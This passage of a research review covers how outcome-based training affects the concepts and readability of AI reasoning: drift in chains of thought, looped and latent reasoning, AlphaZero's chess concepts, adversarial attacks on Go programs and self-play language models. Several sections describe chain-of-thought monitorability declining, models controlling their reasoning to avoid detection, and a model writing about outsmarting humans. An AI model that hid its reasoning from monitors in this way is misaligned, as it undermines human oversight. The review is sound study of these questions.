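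Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, counted the word "wait" in the output of 120 models and intermediate versions of models. Eighteen of them came from applying reinforcement learning directly to base models that didn't use the word. Their accuracy on a set of competition maths problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 began to use "wait" regularly. In another of the 18 models, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the word occurred four times in about 2.4 million tokens. But 13 of 14 models started using it when developers fine-tuned them on written reasoning.

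OLMo-3 is an open model with released versions from every stage of training, which show where its use of "wait" came from. The word occurred about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main part of pretraining and 4.03 times after the next stage, when the training text included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning later raised the rate to about 12.7.

The rewards also changed how OLMo-3 used the word "wait". "Wait," gave way to a plain "wait", and then to strings such as "wait, wait". To test what the word signalled, Kou and colleagues gave the model partial solutions, some with an arithmetic error inserted, and checked whether "wait" or a similar expression appeared in the next two sentences. After reinforcement learning, these expressions distinguished errors from correct steps better than before, but the model also used them more readily overall. A reader who took every "wait" as a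 sign of real doubt would therefore, in some passages, be wrong more often than the improved detection suggests.

The word "wait" almost always came from training text, which supports 1a3orn's view. The change in its form and use is closer to what Schoen describes. The effect also depended on the training recipe, which gives nostalgebraist's view some support. Two published recipes made "wait" more frequent, while a version of GRPO without a KL penalty, starting from one of the same base models, did not. In another experiment, GRPO removed the word after researchers had introduced it by fine-tuning.

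Kou and colleagues also warn against relying on a language model to measure how often another model revises its work. In their tests, the model's ratings sometimes showed the opposite trend from human ratings. The same problem could affect automated measures of legibility.

The other paper, *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026), looks at whole chains of thought. Sullivan and Koller trained three small base models on school maths problems. They trained some copies to imitate written solutions and others with the *DAPO* recipe, which rewarded correct final answers. They ran each combination of model and training method five times, for 30 runs in total.

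To measure legibility, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small chat models then predicted which answer the original model would give. Their input was the partial chain without the question, so they couldn't solve the problem themselves. A second test replaced these chat models with "siblings", other runs of the original model trained by the same method.

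In the table, a negative score means that chains from reinforcement learning were harder to follow than chains from imitation.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Legibility to outside readers | Legibility to siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

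The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer, where the base model tended to invent new questions. Its reasoning stayed as readable as that of the imitators. Llama and Gemma had to learn much more, and their reasoning became harder to follow. The pattern held when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. They conclude that language drifts when a task requires new behaviour, but not when training only has to strengthen what the model can already do.

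The sibling models' difficulty reading one another's chains suggests that different runs drifted in different directions. If every run had found the same more efficient notation, the siblings should have read these chains easily. This fits Schoen's account, in which words drift because nothing constrains their use, and it would make it harder to supervise a model with a closely related one.

The evidence for the link with new tasks is still limited. It comes from three models and one set of problems, and Qwen differs from the other two in ways besides its skill at maths. The outside readers were also very small models, which might struggle with writing that a person would find clumsy but understandable.

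The reasoning chains are mostly clumsy. In one problem, a man takes his new dog to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. The Llama model trained on rewards wrote that the cost of the dog was $100, subtracted the discount, and correctly gave the grooming cost as $70. "Cost of the dog" is the wrong phrase, but the calculation uses the ordinary ideas of price and discount. Nothing in the published examples suggests a mathematical concept that people lack.

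Sullivan and Koller also tested whether the words in a model's chain mattered or only the computation. They replaced the chain with one of similar length that the model had written for a different question. This lowered the probability of the original answer in every model, so the models were using the content of the text. A similar check would help to interpret Jose's 53%, though this result doesn't show that larger models use their nonsense phrases in the same way.

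### A proof that drift is unavoidable

Sullivan and Koller go further and offer a proof that nobody can limit language drift without also limiting the reward. They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = average over questions of D(P ‖ π)

where P gives the probabilities with which people would write each chain and answer. D is the divergence from the earlier section on KL penalties, but in the other direction. It averages ln(P/π) over what people would write, so it becomes very large if the model almost never writes something that people sometimes do.

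Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that rewarding correct answers allows unlimited drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that answers every question correctly after the least human chain of thought possible. This model earns a perfect reward, so the reward can't rule it out. Training by imitation does limit drift, because a model that moved too far from its examples would predict them badly. Both results concern what training permits, and Sullivan and Koller are clear that permitting drift is not the same as causing it.

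The claim that drift must grow with reward depends heavily on the definition. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. A model copies their reasoning word for word, including its usual proportions of different arguments, but makes mistakes less often. If it is wrong 1% of the time, its drift is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ 0.14

The model's drift is about 1.06 if it is wrong once in a million times, and infinite if it is never wrong. All three versions write ordinary human sentences. The measure counts the absence of human mistakes as a change in language, so the theorem holds even for a model whose writing anyone could read.

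Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They point out that on a problem people usually get wrong, most human chains of reasoning lead to wrong answers, so a model that kept those chains but gave the right answers would have to be using the words in a new sense. But the model could instead write the correct arguments that people produce only rarely, in the same language. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better reasoning has to be less readable, and Sullivan and Koller have not yet tested it in an experiment. DeepSeek's small loss in coding measures more directly how much readability reduces performance, though for only one model and one kind of reward.

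### Reasoning without words

A model could also stop writing its reasoning down. Normally, a language model reduces thousands of activations to a single token at each step, and later steps build on that token. Some researchers think this wastes information. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) contrasts this explicit reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model works through several steps in its internal activations. One method is to feed the model's final activations back in as its next input, without choosing a token in between. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train models to reason this way.

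A looped transformer makes a more limited change by passing each token through the same layers more than once before producing the next one. With 22 layers and two loops, for example, it performs 44 layers of computation per token with the weights of 22. The model can still write a chain of thought, but it does more computation between one token and the next.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought, and the chain is less likely to contain incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in unrelated text, and its other tests suggested that Astra behaved better than Sol overall.

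Just before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, another name for looping. Fortune (2026) repeated the report and added that the method leaves part of the model's reasoning outside natural language, where people can't easily check it. Looping therefore seemed a simple explanation for the decline.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, thought that Astra probably does use looping but doubted that looping caused its reduced monitorability. More capable models often need fewer words because they have fewer mistakes to correct. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens for similar results, yet few people would conclude that Sol is much harder to understand. Astra's reduced monitorability was mostly associated with shorter and less informative chains, which greater capability could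 also explain. Raschka also pointed out that a chain of thought was never guaranteed to describe everything a model does.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting confused. He said that the depth of computation in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not confirm or deny that it used loops. If he is right about the depth, Astra can do at most about twice as much sequential work as GPT-4 before it must produce a token. A chain of 1,000 tokens lets a model pass through its layers 1,000 times, each time building on what it has written, so any long calculation would still have to go through the text. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay on the reports, guesses from Pachocki's figure that Astra has three or four loops. It would be more worrying if developers could keep improving results by adding loops.

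A few days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI's ability to rely on written reasoning was gradually diminishing for three reasons. First, models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning free of pressure. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about and controlling their own chains of thought. Third, improved pretraining lets models solve more problems without writing any reasoning.

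None of these reasons involves a change in vocabulary. A chain of thought can be entirely in plain English and still reveal little, because the model did most of its reasoning before it started writing or left something out. The chains o3 wrote were strange to read, but they often revealed a good deal once researchers had worked out what "watchers" meant.

Pachocki's third reason is also unrelated to outcome rewards. If better pretraining lets a model answer a question at once, the model may be using the same concepts as before in fewer steps. A child learning to add 7 and 5 counts aloud, while an adult just says 12. Both use the same concept of addition, although the adult's reasoning is no longer visible. So a shorter chain of thought is not evidence that a model's concepts have become less human.

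Reasoning in activations instead of writing could make a model more likely to move away from human concepts. When a model reasons in writing, it must put each intermediate result into words whose meanings it learned from human text, and later steps depend on those words. This may help keep its concepts close to human ones, even when no one reads the text. When a model reasons in its activations, an outcome reward can strengthen any intermediate results that prove useful, including ones that no word describes. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same problems, one that reasons in writing and one that reasons in its activations, and using a crosscoder to find which copy develops more features that the other lacks.

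## What game-playing programs trained without human games learned

All the language models in the previous sections started from human text, so researchers have to look elsewhere to see which concepts a system would develop without it. They can study programs that learn board games by playing against themselves. These programs also come close to providing a test of Olah's curve, because their training keeps rewarding improvement after they have passed the best human players. The most closely studied is AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

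AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network starts with random weights and improves through a loop:

1. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a prediction of the game's result.
2. The search explores possible continuations, mostly ones that the network rates highly, and uses the network to evaluate the positions they lead to. In the chess runs described below, it did this 800 times per move. This produces a new set of move probabilities, which are usually better than the network's first guess.
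3. AlphaZero plays both sides of many games this way, with some randomness for variety.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the results of the games. The improved network then guides the search in new games.

AlphaZero's network learns to predict the results of its search, and the improved network then makes the search better. Nothing in this loop rewards AlphaZero for representing a position the way people do.

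Programs trained without human games are the cleanest test available, but AlphaZero still started with some human concepts, such as a bishop and a legal move. Its input has a separate 8 × 8 grid for each type of piece, and its search follows the rules of chess. It had to learn that a queen is worth more than a bishop and that an exposed king is in danger.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network at many points during a million steps of training. They treated a concept as a formula that gives each position a number. Some of the formulas came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written human ideas such as king safety into its evaluation of positions. The researchers wrote another 116, many for simpler features such as pins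 and forks.

Researchers trained a linear probe for each concept at every layer and every stage of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They scored most probes by r², which is 1 if the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. They also trained probes on the raw board and on the network before any training. Many concepts scored low in both cases, so a high score after training showed that training had made the concept easier for a linear probe to predict.

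For many concepts, scores stayed low until about training step 32,000 and then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically increased over the first ten of the 20 layers and then levelled off. The r² for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position exceeded 0.75. The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run that started from different random weights.

A probe can't show whether the network uses a concept, so McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result from a few human concepts. Material, the total value of a side's pieces, and space, the territory it controls, began to contribute after 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) contributed only after 8,000 steps, and became much more important from about 32,000. When the researchers used only the numbers of each piece,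 the piece values that best predicted AlphaZero's forecast approached those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results, and described a similar order. The version from step 16,000 misjudged material, and much of the later improvement was in king safety.

These results are still correlations. McGrath and colleagues did not alter a concept inside the network to see whether AlphaZero's moves changed, so the network could be relying on something that usually correlates with king safety.

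The probes did poorly on some concepts, a disproportionate number of which involved pawns. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), the study's longer first version, gives the example of the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and reports that a few other concepts scored near zero throughout. The method may explain the poor results on pawns, since each probe could use only a small share of a layer's 16,384 activations, and there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces. A low score therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero lacked the concept.

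The best evidence for a downturn like the one in Olah's curve comes from concepts that became easier to predict from AlphaZero's network and then harder again as it grew stronger. Stockfish's measure of threats followed this pattern. Stockfish's score for material also became less predictable from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. But these are one engine's formulas, and a strong human player might disagree with them too. A simple count of the difference in pieces and whether the opponent could deliver checkmate on the next move both became easier to predict in the later layers of the trained network. AlphaZero seems to have kept the basic concepts while departing from Stockfish's way of scoring them.

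Some of the disagreements had a simple explanation. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest from the real one. The probe was too favourable to White in 12 of these, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange. Stockfish's formula doesn't need to account for this because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network has to look ahead. A person can easily understand this difference once someone points it out.

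Much of the network is still unexplained. The researchers also broke its activations into components without using a list of human concepts, and they could not interpret most of the components in the later layers. These layers might contain concepts that people lack, or they might just compute which move to play.

### AlphaZero's openings compared with human history

AlphaZero's choice of openings changed in a different order from human choices, which is some evidence against a single natural path to chess mastery. Early recorded human games nearly all begin by advancing the pawn in front of the king, and players adopted other first moves over the following centuries. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and gradually narrowed them down.

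McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves in bits. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, it was 0.33 bits, about the same as choosing evenly among 1.3 moves. By the end of the 20th century, it had risen to 1.87 bits, or 3.7 moves, in top-level play. AlphaZero's variety fell during training from 4.32 bits to 2.86, or from 20 moves to about seven. But the comparison is uneven because the historical games come mostly from fairly strong players, while AlphaZero's include games from early in training, when it played at a beginner's level.

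Separate training runs of AlphaZero also produced different opening preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. One run gave 93% probability to the first reply, and another gave 89% to the second. The runs had developed similar concepts, so this difference is not evidence that they understood chess differently. When two moves are equally good, small chance differences early in training can determine which one a network prefers.

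### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath's probes could find only concepts that people already had. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts unknown to people, then tried to teach them.

They first looked for layers likely to contain such concepts. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, did the same with positions from grandmasters' games, and counted the independent directions each set of activations covered. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. Layer 23, in the part of the network that chooses moves, also showed a gap. The raw positions showed no such gap, so it didn't arise simply because AlphaZero's games contained more varied positions.

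To find positions that required advanced knowledge, Schut and colleagues took two strong versions of AlphaZero, one slightly better than the other, and kept the positions where they preferred different moves. In each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that could explain the choice:

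minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in a rejected line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the chosen line as at the same step of the rejected one. It also needs a minimum margin, because otherwise a direction of all zeros would satisfy it. If the plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum keeps most of the numbers in v at zero, so the concept depends on few activations. The optimisation problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a merely good one.

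Many of the resulting directions represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways.

The teachability filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20% of the positions that illustrated the concept. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities in some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained a student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less. The filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

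The novelty filter tested whether a concept fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. Schut and colleagues reconstructed v from the main directions in each set of games and calculated

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this value was positive for every number of directions they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The test is a rough measure of whether people know an idea, because a grandmaster may understand a plan that rarely comes up in human games.

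Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. Each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
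|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. The grandmasters improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two. (The paper gives grandmaster 4's gain as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 better than 7 of 15.)

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it had no control group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some concepts, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The grandmasters may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely because grandmasters search for unusual ideas all the time, but they can't rule it out. To test it, they could have shown some grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they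 did with the student networks, before giving them the second set of puzzles.

The puzzles give some idea of what a machine concept can look like. In one, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would first put the bishop on a different square, provoke Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and then retreat to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move leaves the king more exposed, so White can give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. A player described another plan from the same concept as useful but "not natural". Every step makes sense in terms of king safety, material and piece placement, but people would rarely combine these ideas this way.

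These concepts add to human chess knowledge and lie in the machine-only region of the picture that Hewitt and colleagues drew. The study can't show how much of that region people could learn, because the teachability filter was designed to remove whatever the student network failed to learn. The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, so it already represented chess in a similar way. Concepts that are harder to convey might have failed the filter, or the method might have missed them because it considered only concepts that correspond to a single direction. But much of what the filter removed was probably useless or specific to one position, so the 97.6% doesn't estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people.

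### A chess network whose human concepts seem to fade

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reported a more pessimistic result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind language models, that plays chess at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares deep in enemy territory where a knight is hard to dislodge). In the early layers, the best probes reached about 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%. They concluded that the network's representations become more alien as they become more useful for winning games.

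Google DeepMind trained this network to predict how Stockfish would evaluate the possible moves in positions from online games between people. Because it learned from human games and an engine rather than by self-play, it can't show which concepts a system develops without either.

Lomasov and colleagues also compared layers of one finished network, not versions of it from different stages of training. A deeper layer is a later step in the same calculation, so the fall in accuracy doesn't show that the concepts faded as the network learned to play better.

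The chess transformer may have used the information and then discarded it. Its layers near the output have to evaluate a move, and may no longer need to represent a knight outpost separately. McGrath and colleagues saw a similar fall in AlphaZero for threats and material, and suggested that the later layers had either dropped the information or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

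The high accuracy in the early layers is also hard to interpret. Lomasov and colleagues don't report how well a probe would do on the raw board or on an untrained network, the two comparisons that McGrath and colleagues made. Three of their six concepts concern pawns, whose positions are part of the input, so a probe on an early layer could score well even if the layer only passed the input along.

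The probes may have been weak. The standard chess positions came from a collection of only 1,500, while each layer represents a token with 1,024 numbers. One type of probe could use every token in the position, including the one the other probes relied on, so it should have been able to do about as well as they did. Instead it scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower on most concepts, which means part of the low accuracy comes from the method.

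Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorised openings don't help. They report that accuracy fell by 10–20%, and see this as evidence that the network memorised patterns instead of learning abstract concepts. Their table shows smaller falls for most concepts, of about 1 to 12 percentage points. The network also plays Chess960 much worse, at a level closer to an amateur's, so it probably depends on familiar positions. But a network can fail to generalise a human concept as easily as an alien one.

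Results from other chess networks don't show a steady move away from human concepts either. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) worked out which moves each layer of another transformer would select, and measured how far those moves favoured concepts from Stockfish's evaluation. These preferences changed erratically in the early layers and were stable in the middle ones.

Monroe and Chalmers developed a family of strong chess transformers, and in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) they argue that the largest understands chess in a more human way than conventional engines do. Their example is a fortress, a defensive arrangement that lets the weaker side draw because the opponent can't break in. In one position, the model gave 93% probability to the only move that draws. Stockfish, a top conventional engine, searched 11 billion positions and still evaluated the position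 as won for the other side. Monroe and Chalmers picked this example, but it shows that a chess transformer can recognise a human concept in a position where Stockfish misses it.

### What superhuman Go programs missed

Go programs provide better evidence of a real gap. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, so players have to judge whether each group is safe from capture.

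In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The attacker won 97% of games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any human player, and 72% even when KataGo examined 10 million possibilities per move, which can take more than an hour.

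The attacker is a poor player that loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the attacker's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, including one in which he gave it a nine-stone head start. Other people have used the same strategy against several other leading Go programs.

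A person who knows the rules can see that a ring of stones is in trouble when it is running out of empty points. KataGo judged the safety of ordinary groups better than any human but misjudged rings. Its concept of a safe group matched the human one in nearly every position in normal play, but not in positions that self-play rarely produced. A probe for safety trained on ordinary games would probably have missed the difference.

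KataGo's developer began to include ring positions in its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether this and two other defences worked:

- Training on ring positions made KataGo safe from the original attack. But a newly trained attacker, which used a larger ring, won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even with deep search.
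- The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. It learned to beat the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of its computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used a moderate amount of search. With eight times as much search, the defender lost only 4%. However, the last attacker in the series still won 42% of games against a much deeper search.
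- The original programs all used a type of network that processes small neighbourhoods of the board, which might have made it hard to follow a long ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play to top human level, and it lost 78% of games to an attacker adapted to it.

Human players see only slight differences between the rings and find them equally easy to deal with. Training on one kind of ring didn't protect the programs against the others, which suggests that they had learned particular shapes instead of the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself never faces an opponent that sets out to build rings, so a mistaken way of judging groups can persist through millions of games. They didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

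The evidence comes mostly from games and does not fully support Tseng and colleagues' claim that the programs fail to represent ring shapes at all. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without, and found clear differences in a small part of KataGo's network. The network therefore responded to the ring in some way, even though it evaluated the position incorrectly. Nobody has shown whether it lacked the right concept or had part of it and failed to use it.

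### How far board games can speak for other domains

Machines are unusually likely to learn human concepts from board games. The rules of chess define check and make a queen more useful than a pawn for any player, human or not, so representing check and the value of pieces helps a system predict who will win. Even Yudkowsky expects an AI to represent such facts about its environment in a recognisable form. Chess has no counterpart to fairness or honesty, which depend on what people care about. AlphaZero's concept of king safety is therefore evidence that a system can learn some human-like concepts without human text, but it is very weak evidence about whether a system would develop human values without that text.

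Language models also differ from AlphaZero in learning from human text before any outcome-based training begins. Even if AlphaZero's concepts had been completely alien, a language model might have kept the human concepts it started with. AlphaZero started without human concepts of strategy, so it can't show whether outcome-based training would replace such concepts in a model that already had them.

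Failures like those in Go probably occur in other domains too. The rules of Go define capture exactly, and KataGo played a huge number of games, yet it still learned a flawed way of judging which groups were safe. The flaw was easy to confirm once an opponent exploited it, because KataGo lost its stones and then the game. If an AI system had an equally flawed concept of a safe medicine or an honest answer, there might be no rule that exposed the mistake, and people would have to notice it themselves.

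## Language models trained on what they and other models produce

AlphaZero could learn without human games because the rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won. Most language model tasks have no such rules, but a growing share of the models' training material still comes from models, through one of two loops. In one, a single model sets itself tasks, attempts them and learns from its successes. Because this loop rewards success, it can strengthen methods that no person uses. In the other, developers train successive models, each on text that earlier models wrote. This loop mostly copies, so it should mainly lose or distort what the earlier models had learned.

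### A model that sets its own problems

The best-known example of the first loop comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*. They started with models pretrained on ordinary text and code, and gave them no further problems or answers. Each task involves a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from a description and several examples of what it does. One round of training goes like this:

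1. The model looks at a few of its own earlier tasks and writes a new one that should differ from them. The very first example was a function that returns whatever it receives.
2. Python runs the program and rejects it if it crashes, uses forbidden modules or gives different results when run twice. Otherwise, the true output becomes the answer key.
3. The model attempts the task eight times to measure its difficulty. If a share s of the attempts succeed, the proposal earns a reward of 1 − s, or nothing if s is 0 or 1.
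4. The model solves a batch of tasks and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that Python confirms.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the same network for both jobs.

A task the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, while one it solves four times earns 0.5. The reward therefore favours tasks the model can only just solve, which must get harder as the model improves. The objective has no KL penalty, so nothing in it keeps the model near human text.

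A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way raised its average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. Larger models gained more. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from another training method that used existing maths problems.

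When Zhao and colleagues trained a general 7-billion-parameter model only to solve tasks, not to set them, it kept about 80% of the improvement it gained from training on both. It could already write useful problems because it had learned from human code. The published tasks are also familiar, such as manipulating strings or finding the area of a triangle with Heron's formula. Zhao and colleagues encouraged this by prompting the model for something like an IQ test and suggesting standard structures such as trees and queues. The term "zero data" is therefore accurate only for the stage after pretraining.

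Zhao and colleagues flagged two kinds of odd reasoning. In one, a model working in English switched to Chinese to write a reminder not to count the same pair of numbers twice, much as R1-Zero mixed languages. In the other, which they called the "uh-oh moment", the Llama model was designing a deliberately convoluted function and wrote that its aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They took this as a sign that such systems still need oversight. The sentence is unpleasant, but it sounds like a film villain's dialogue, and the prompt had asked for a puzzle that would challenge a test subject. Neither example contains an idea that people lack. The study did not compare the models' internal features before and after training, so less visible changes remain possible.

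### Longer runs and weaker checks

Python can't check the answers to most questions. R-Zero, another method from 2025, replaces it with a vote. The solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the task-setter earns

reward = 1 − 2 · |p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when the solver agrees with itself half the time. But if the solver makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, the mistake becomes the answer key.

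Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, describe "concept drift" as one of the main problems with this kind of training. They mean that the model reinforces its own biases and moves away from facts and sense, not that it develops new internal concepts. They also found that R-Zero's questions became less varied. A measure of variety based on pairs of neighbouring words fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become extremely long.

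Their remedy, R-Few, shows the task-setter up to five questions from a human-made collection each time it writes a new question, and also trains the solver on some of the collection. The table gives average scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% of the collection | 49.9 | 55.1 |
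| R-Few with 5% of the collection | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Conventional training on the whole collection | 54.3 | 56.0 |

For the larger model, about 11,600 human-written questions were as useful as all 232,000. They also kept the length and variety of the generated questions stable, so a small amount of human data can have a large effect on what a model writes.

Without an anchor, long runs tend to get worse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9. To find out whether each round contained anything new, they fitted a small language model to the previous round's text and calculated

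C = (its average prediction error on the new text) − (its average prediction error on the old text)

C reached zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had run out of new material to learn from. But they show that C equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, which measures how varied the text is. These two terms can cancel out if the questions become less like those in the earlier round and more like each other. C can therefore be zero even if the questions are still changing, as well as when they have stopped.

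Other systems vary in how long they keep improving. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains models to use a search engine, improved little after its second round, while *MM-Zero* (2026), which works with images, was still improving after five. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) suggests that self-play works less well in language than in games because nothing checks a question as strictly as the rules of a game check a move. Counting the different words in a set of questions doesn't ensure variety, because newly worded questions can keep exercising the same few skills, according to *R-Diverse* (2026).

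Model-written problems can become strange even with a perfect answer checker. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), models set and solved problems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Over long runs, such training tends to produce artificially complicated problems that earn the task-setter a reward without helping the solver. To counter this, the same model also acted as a guide, scoring each problem for its relevance to unsolved theorems and for how "clean and natural" it was. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each.

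The guide presumably learned what counts as natural from the human mathematics in its pretraining data. If so, a human concept made self-play more productive, and developers have a practical reason to preserve it. *CompassPlay* (2026) also found outside guidance useful. Its method rewards tasks that push the solver in the same direction as a set of reference tasks, and with an external set it did better than Absolute Zero's method in both coding and maths. When the references were the solver's own proofs, the task-setter could learn to copy them.

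Some newer proposals would weaken the human influence. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) suggests rewarding tasks from regions with low probability under the model's pretraining, which in effect rewards moving away from typical human text. *SCOPE* (2026) applies self-play to creative writing and other tasks with no single correct answer, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge together with the task-setter and the solver. If the judge changes along with the writing it grades, its scores could rise while people like the writing less. Comparing its scores with ratings from people outside the training loop would show whether this was happening.

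### How earlier agents drifted from English

Researchers met a simpler form of this problem before large language models existed. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to divide books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each agent. The agents first learned from human negotiations, then practised with each other and were rewarded for the value of the items they obtained. When both agents kept learning, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one agent fixed after its training on human dialogues and regularly gave the other more training on those dialogues.

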